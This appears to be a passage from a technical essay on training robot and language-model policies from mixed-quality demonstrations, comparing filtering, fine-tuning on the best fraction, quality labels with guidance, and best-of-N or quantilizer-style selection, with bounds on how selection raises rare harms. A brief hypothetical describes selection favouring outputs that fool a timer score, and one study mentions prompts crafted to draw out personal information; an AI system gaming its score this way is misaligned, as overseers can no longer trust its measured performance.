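The finding that large models benefit from unfiltered text does not mean that a robot should imitate unfiltered demonstrations. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict clean text from the text before it. After a few sentences of a biology lesson, a model can predict that more biology will follow, not spam, so what it learned from spam does little harm. A robot's camera shows a shirt on a table, but not whether to fold it like a good operator or a bad one. A model trained to imitate all the demonstrations will therefore mix good and bad folding, however large the model is.

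In one of Mohri and colleagues' tests, adding shuffled documents improved predictions averaged over whole documents, but not predictions of the first token, when there is no earlier text to show whether the document is shuffled. A robot policy that sees only the current image may similarly lack context throughout an episode.

Mohri and colleagues distinguish unusual inputs, which large models tolerate well, from wrong answers to familiar inputs, which they expect to do harm. To analyse wrong answers, they consider a model that predicts by looking up similar training examples. Suppose there is one right action in a given situation, and a share g of the similar examples show it. If a filter keeps a fraction t of those examples and a fraction f of the ones showing a wrong action, it reduces the KL divergence of the right answer from the model's prediction by

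−log(g + (1 − g) × f/t).

Filtering helps if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong demonstrations (f) than of the correct ones (t). Suppose 70 per cent of demonstrations grip a sleeve correctly, and the filter keeps 40 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. The divergence falls by 0.25 nats. If instead the shirt is inside out, and turning it properly takes so long that a filter for speed keeps only 1 per cent of the correct demonstrations and 5 per cent of the hasty, wrong ones, the divergence rises by 0.79 nats.

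The web seems to contain few wrong answers of this type. When Mohri and colleagues searched their crawl for documents related to astronomy exam questions, they found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. Pools of demonstrations can be much more contradictory, as in Chen and colleagues' mixtures of reliable and unreliable grips.

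In robotics too, heavily repeated data probably has little value, and some rejected data is probably useful. A slow or clumsy demonstration still shows how cloth moves when a gripper pulls it, much as a shuffled document still shows which words occur together. But behaviour cloning also copies the clumsiness, so a laboratory needs a way to learn from rejected demonstrations without imitating them.

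## Training on all the data while still selecting the best

A laboratory can train a model on all its demonstrations and select for quality later. It can fine-tune the trained model on the best fraction, label every demonstration by quality during training and request the best label when using the model, or sample several outputs from the trained model and keep a good one. All three methods use the full dataset, but they differ in how much of the guarantee from selection they preserve.

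### Fine-tuning on the best fraction

The largest test on human data uses StarCraft II, a computer game in which two players build bases and command armies in real time. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) started from nearly 5 million recorded online games and kept those between players with a skill rating above 3500, the top 22 per cent. Each game provides two demonstrations, one per player, so this left about 2.8 million demonstrations. They trained behaviour-cloning models on different subsets of these and tested each model against the strongest built-in bot without unfair advantages.

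| Main training | Demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Demonstrations | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | None | – | 84% |
| Rating above 6000, wins and losses | 64,894 | None | – | 65% |
| Rating above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | None | – | 51% |
| Rating above 3500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | Rating above 6200, wins only | 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the better players, at p = 0.023, lowered the win rate by 19 percentage points. Keeping only their wins lowered it by another 14 points. Online matchmaking pairs players of similar skill, so the winner of a game is usually not much better than the loser, and keeping only wins halved the data for little gain in quality. Yet the best model in the table was trained first on all the data and then with the strictest filter, p = 0.008.

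Repetition probably explains part of the fall. A standard training run covered 10 billion observations, which is about three passes over the whole pool but roughly 120 over the subset of 64,894 demonstrations and 240 over the subset of 32,447. Mathieu and colleagues found that a random tenth of the pool was almost as good as the whole, while much smaller subsets were clearly worse. A filter at p = 0.1 might therefore have helped, but they report no results for p between 0.023 and 1.

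They trained only one model for each row, but fine-tuning also helped against other opponents. In games among several trained agents, the fine-tuned model's Elo rating was 105 points above the plain clone's, which corresponds to winning about 65 per cent of games between the two.

The method of training on a large set of games and then fine-tuning on the best ones comes from the original AlphaStar project of 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained on 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3500, then fine-tuned on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6200. Fine-tuning raised the win rate against a built-in bot from 87 to 96 per cent in games where both sides played the same StarCraft race.

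The agents were still far weaker than the players they were fine-tuned to imitate. Their average rating in online play was 3,699, higher than 84 per cent of human players but close to the bottom of the pool they had learned from. Under the game's rating formula, an agent with that rating would beat a player rated 6,200 less than once in 100,000 games. Fine-tuning improved the agents, but they acquired almost none of the skill that separates the best players from the rest.

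Robot developers now use a similar sequence. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a single task, such as folding laundry or making espresso. This is a weaker test of selection than the StarCraft example, because the second stage selected demonstrations by task rather than by quality.

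### Why fine-tuning needs fewer demonstrations

Good and bad operators both have to find the shirt in the camera image, close the gripper on the cloth and avoid hitting the table. A model can learn such shared skills from the whole pool, and then needs the kept demonstrations only to learn what the best operators do differently.

Suppose the best operators differ from the rest in only 10 of the model's 100 parameters. In the regular case, each parameter contributes an error of 1/(2n), where n is the number of demonstrations that inform it. With a pool of N = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the total error is

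90/(2 × 10,000) + 10/(2 × 100) = 0.0545 nats.

Training from scratch on the 100 kept demonstrations gives 0.5 nats, about nine times as much as fine-tuning. If the best operators differed from the rest in all 100 parameters, fine-tuning would not have this advantage.

This calculation is optimistic because nobody knows in advance which parameters should change. A short run at a low learning rate is a rough substitute for knowing, since it leaves most parameters near their earlier values unless the new data strongly support changing them. Mathieu and colleagues fine-tuned with a fiftieth of the original learning rate and a tenth as many observations.

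Fine-tuning also helps with situations that filtering nearly removes from the data. In the earlier example, filtering for speed kept about one of the pool's 100 demonstrations with inside-out shirts. A fine-tuned model has also trained on the other 99. It may handle such shirts as slowly as an average operator, but a model trained only on the kept demonstrations would have little basis for handling them at all. Fine-tuning can also erode this skill, because almost none of the kept demonstrations include inside-out shirts. Mixing a few ordinary demonstrations into the second stage would reduce that risk.

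A smaller error lowers the limit on rare harms. In the earlier case of a one-in-a-million harm, with a pool of a million demonstrations and p = 0.01, the limit on the harm's probability falls from 0.0065 to about 0.0011 if only 10 of 100 parameters have to change. That is still 11 times the 0.0001 that selection alone would allow.

### Rejected behaviour that persists

Fine-tuning makes the kept demonstrations more probable but doesn't directly penalise the rejected ones. A bad habit becomes rarer only because good behaviour becomes more probable. Once the habit is rare, removing it entirely would barely reduce the training loss, so a short run may not eliminate it.

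In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured how much unwanted behaviour remained in small language models trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text, some of which contained personal information such as email addresses. An automatic detector scored each sentence. Some models learned from these scores throughout training. Others started with ordinary training and used the scores only in the second half or the last tenth of training.

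| When training used the scores | Items of personal information per character generated |
|---|---|
| Throughout | 0.0013 |
| Second half only | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth only | 0.0023 |

The difference was larger when Korbak and colleagues tried to provoke the behaviour. They had another language model write prompts to draw out personal information and improve them over ten rounds. The model trained with the scores throughout was as bad after ten rounds as a fine-tuned model was after one. Developers usually spend much less than a tenth of training on fine-tuning, so ordinary practice could leave more of the behaviour in place.

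Leftover behaviour need not break the selection guarantee. Suppose fine-tuning stops early, and the policy follows the selected distribution with probability 1 − λ and the whole human distribution with probability λ. The probability of any behaviour is then at most

(1 − λ)/p + λ

times its human level, which is never more than 1/p. With p = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the largest possible rise is about 80 times instead of 100. The cost is lower performance, since a fifth of the episodes are ordinary ones.

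That doesn't help much if the purpose of filtering was to remove a harm. If a laboratory discards every demonstration with a torn shirt, a policy that exactly imitates the kept set never tears one, but this mixture still tears them at a fifth of the human rate. A real network may also learn a distribution that is not a mixture of the two, and then do things that neither group of operators did.

### Training with quality labels

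A designer can also label each demonstration "top" or "other" and give the model the label as an extra input. The model trains on all the demonstrations and learns how behaviour differs between the labels. When the model is used, the designer always supplies "top". Return conditioning, described earlier, works the same way but uses a number instead of the label.

If the label marks the top fraction p of whole demonstrations, a perfect model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a behaviour x given the label is

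μ(x) × P(top | x)/p.

P(top | x) is 1 for the best behaviours and 0 for the rest, so P(x | top) is μ(x)/p for the best behaviours and 0 for the rest. The selection guarantee then holds as it does for filtering.

Korbak and colleagues compared this method, which they call conditional training, with filtering and three other ways of using the scores. They placed a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. When generating text, they started from the "good" marker and prevented the model from producing the "bad" one.

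Labels reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, even though the models had still learned from toxic text. The labelled models also did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding. Filtering was the closest competitor. It produced the cleanest Python code of any method and did at least as well as labels on a test of whether code worked, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much more capable model.

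Amin and colleagues have since applied the label method to robots. In their system, a second network estimates how many steps remain until a task succeeds. Actions that lower this estimate by more than a threshold receive the text "Advantage: positive", and other actions receive "Advantage: negative". The threshold differs between tasks, so actions on a fitted sheet are not compared with actions on a pair of socks. Amin and colleagues also mark every human correction as positive, which assumes that the person correcting the robot always acts well.

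The model then practised on real robots, and each new batch of attempts joined the training data with its own labels. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time at folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. Practice also more than doubled the number of successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso. These gains come from the new data as well as from the labels, so they don't show how well labels would work on a fixed pool of human demonstrations.

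Softer weighting trains on all the data but counts better examples more heavily. It did worse than labels in comparisons by Korbak and colleagues and by Amin and colleagues. However, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that combining it with return conditioning and a penalty for straying from the data raised scores by 8 per cent for one model type and 18 per cent for the other.

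### How robot labels weaken the guarantee

The simple guarantee doesn't cover Amin and colleagues' system, for two reasons. Their labels apply to single actions, so the factor of 1/p can compound from one action to the next. Their pool also includes the robot's own attempts, so if each round raises a behaviour to at most 1/p times its share of the current pool, two rounds can raise it to nearly 1/p² times its share of the human demonstrations.

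Some systems also exaggerate the effect of the label, a technique called guidance. The model predicts an action with the label and without it, then moves further in the direction of the difference. In the ideal case, guidance of strength β gives each action a probability proportional to

μ(a) × P(positive | a)^β.

At β = 1 this is ordinary label conditioning. Suppose people choose one action 1 per cent of the time and it always earns the positive label, while other actions earn it 29 per cent of the time. About 30 per cent of all actions are positive. Requesting the label multiplies the action's probability by the full factor of 1/p, raising it to 3.4 per cent. With β = 3 it rises to 29 per cent, far above the cap of 3.4 per cent.

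Amin and colleagues prefer to set a stricter threshold for the label, partly because they found that strong guidance can make a robot's movements aggressive. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a desktop robot that does combine labelled and unlabelled predictions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trains across 96 robots, tests the label method as a baseline, with the top 30 per cent of video frames marked as positive and a guidance strength of 1.

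### Rare labels

Marking the top 30 per cent of demonstrations gives a model plenty of positive examples. The top 1 per cent is much harder to learn, because a label that rare has little effect on the training loss.

Consider a model that ignores the label and imitates the whole pool. On the top demonstrations it loses log(1/p) nats compared with a perfect model, and on the others it loses log(1/(1 − p)). Its average loss per demonstration is therefore higher by

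p × log(1/p) + (1 − p) × log(1/(1 − p)).

| Fraction with the top label, p | Extra training loss from ignoring the label, nats | Divergence from the selected distribution, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.0079 | 6.91 |

As the label gets rarer, ignoring it raises the average training loss less but hurts performance more when the model is used. A designer could easily miss this failure by looking only at the average loss, but measuring the loss separately on the top demonstrations would reveal it.

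Even a common label can be too weak to change how a model plays. Mathieu and colleagues labelled each StarCraft demonstration as a win or a loss, then conditioned the trained model on winning. They noticed no difference in its play, and the model seemed to ignore the label. Half of all demonstrations are wins, so the label carries 0.69 nats of information per game. A typical game has more than 1,200 recorded decisions, so the average is about 0.0005 nats per decision.

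They attribute the failure to luck and to a limit on what return conditioning can learn. An opponent's mistakes can turn bad play into a win. One game might also have an excellent opening and a poor finish, while another has the reverse. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* shows that a model that conditions on the final result cannot in general combine the two good halves, even with unlimited data.

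Every model in the same experiments also received the player's rating as an input during training, and Mathieu and colleagues set it to the highest value when they ran the models. The unfiltered clone's 84 per cent win rate therefore already includes any benefit from this setting. Fine-tuning still added five points, which suggests that the rating alone had not captured everything the models could learn from the best demonstrations.

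The selection guarantee weakens in the same way. If a labelled model's average error over the whole pool is ε, its error on the top label can be as large as ε/p, because the top demonstrations make up only a fraction p of the pool. With ε = d/(2N), this bound is d/(2pN), the same as for filtering. The true error can be much lower when the model shares what it learns between labels, but training on all the data doesn't guarantee this sharing.

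### Selecting among the model's outputs

A laboratory can train the model to imitate all the demonstrations and select the best outputs only when the model is used. Like the quantilizer built on a generative model, the system samples many outputs for each situation, scores them, and returns one at random from the top fraction p.

This method has an advantage over filtering because it compares only candidates for the same situation. It compares ways of folding the same shirt, while filtering can favor demonstrations with easier shirts. The factor of 1/p therefore applies equally to large, small and inside-out shirts. The designer can also change p without retraining.

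The disadvantage is that selection now acts on the model's behaviour instead of on human behaviour. Let π be the model, ε its divergence KL(μ‖π) after training on all N demonstrations, and m the human probability of a harmful event B. The earlier limit for rare events, applied without filtering, gives

π(B) ≤ (√m + √ε)².

Keeping the top fraction multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/p. If π_p is the distribution after selection, then

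π_p(B) ≤ (1/p) × (√m + √ε)².

In the regular case, ε is d/(2N), and the limit is exactly the same as for a model trained on filtered demonstrations. Filtering raises the error because the model has less data to learn from, while sampling multiplies the effect of an unchanged error.

The limits differ when error falls more slowly than 1/n. If it falls as n^(−b), filtering multiplies the error by p^(−b), but sampling can still multiply the probability of a mistake by 1/p. For p = 0.1 this gives:

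| How error falls with more data | Filtering before training | Selecting at use |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1/√n | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Not at all | No increase | 10 times |

In the earlier example, with an error of 0.05/√n and a pool of a million, a mistake that no person makes could have a probability of up to about 0.0005 with filtering at p = 0.01, and up to about 0.005 with sampling. If the model cannot represent human behaviour exactly and so has a permanent error of 0.01 nats, sampling at p = 0.01 could produce such a mistake in nearly every output.

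Even where the limits are equal, sampling is more likely to approach its limit, because it can select the model's mistakes when they score highly. Suppose a clone drops the shirt once in a thousand attempts, and the timer counts an empty gripper as a finished fold. Drops then record the fastest times, so selecting the top 1 per cent of attempts returns a drop one time in ten.

Mathieu and colleagues saw both the benefit and what may be this danger. One of their models planned ahead at each decision, using predicted outcomes to choose among about 20 candidate actions. This search raised its Elo rating from 1425 to 1578, the highest of their six agents and 93 points above the fine-tuned clone. But when they trained a new model on the actions the search had chosen, that model played worse with search than without it. They suspect that the repeated search found unusual actions whose value the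 model overestimated. Their search differs from a quantilizer, but both favour high-scoring actions.

### The cost of sampling

Getting an output in the top fraction p takes about 1/p draws on average, which gives the earlier figure of about a hundred for the top 1 per cent. If the system knows the cut-off score and draws until an output passes, 5 per cent of decisions will take more than about 3/p draws, or 300 at p = 0.01. The cut-off depends on the situation, so finding it takes further draws.

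Best-of-N sampling needs no cut-off. The system draws a fixed number of outputs, k (N is the pool size here), and returns the highest-scoring one. It can return a harmful output only if at least one of the k draws is harmful, so the chance of this is at most k times the chance that a single draw from the model is harmful. For k = 10, the limit is a factor of 10, the same as for selection at p = 0.1.

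If no two outputs tie, the best of k has a KL divergence from the model of

log k − (k − 1)/k nats.

For k = 10 the divergence is 1.40 nats, compared with 2.30 for exact selection of the top tenth. It is smaller because the selection is weaker. The best of ten outputs beats 91 per cent of the model's outputs on average, while a random member of the top tenth beats 95 per cent. The smaller divergence gives no extra protection, since the cap is the same. Matching the 95 per cent takes 19 draws, which raises the cap to 19. For a fixed cap, exact selection gives the higher average rank, as Taylor's theorem requires.

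Sampling suits text better than physical work. A language model can write ten complete answers and discard nine. A robot folding a shirt has to choose a plan before it acts, so it must predict how each plan would turn out, and those predictions add errors. A value network that Mathieu and colleagues trained for a different agent predicted the eventual winner correctly at only 72 per cent of steps.

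The compounding described earlier occurs when a robot selects one movement at a time, and also when a laboratory combines methods. Fine-tuning on the top tenth and then returning the best of ten outputs can raise the probability of a behaviour a hundredfold, even if the fine-tuning is perfect. Measured as a maximum log-ratio, the two selections together use 4.6 nats of the margin, instead of the 2.3 that either would use alone.

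For a laboratory with a fixed pool of demonstrations and a small p, the StarCraft results favour trying fine-tuning first. The fine-tuned model needs to produce only one output at use, so there is no selection by score that could favour its mistakes. Labels are a good choice when the top group is large. Sampling several outputs and keeping the best-scoring one is a good choice when each output takes little compute and the score is hard to fool. The table compares these methods with plain filtering.

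| Method | Data used | Cost at use | Status of the 1/p bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then train | Best pN demonstrations | One draw | Holds for a perfect copy; error from learning on pN demonstrations comes on top |
| Train on all, then fine-tune on the best | All N, then the best pN again | One draw | Holds for a perfect copy, and for a mixture with ordinary human behaviour; error is often smaller than with filtering |
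| Train on all with quality labels | All N, with labels | One draw, or two predictions with guidance | Holds for a perfect model if labels apply to whole demonstrations; strong guidance can break it, and rare labels may have little effect |
| Train on all, then select among outputs | All N | About 1/p draws, each with a score | Holds relative to the model, not to people; selection can make the model's own errors up to 1/p times as common |
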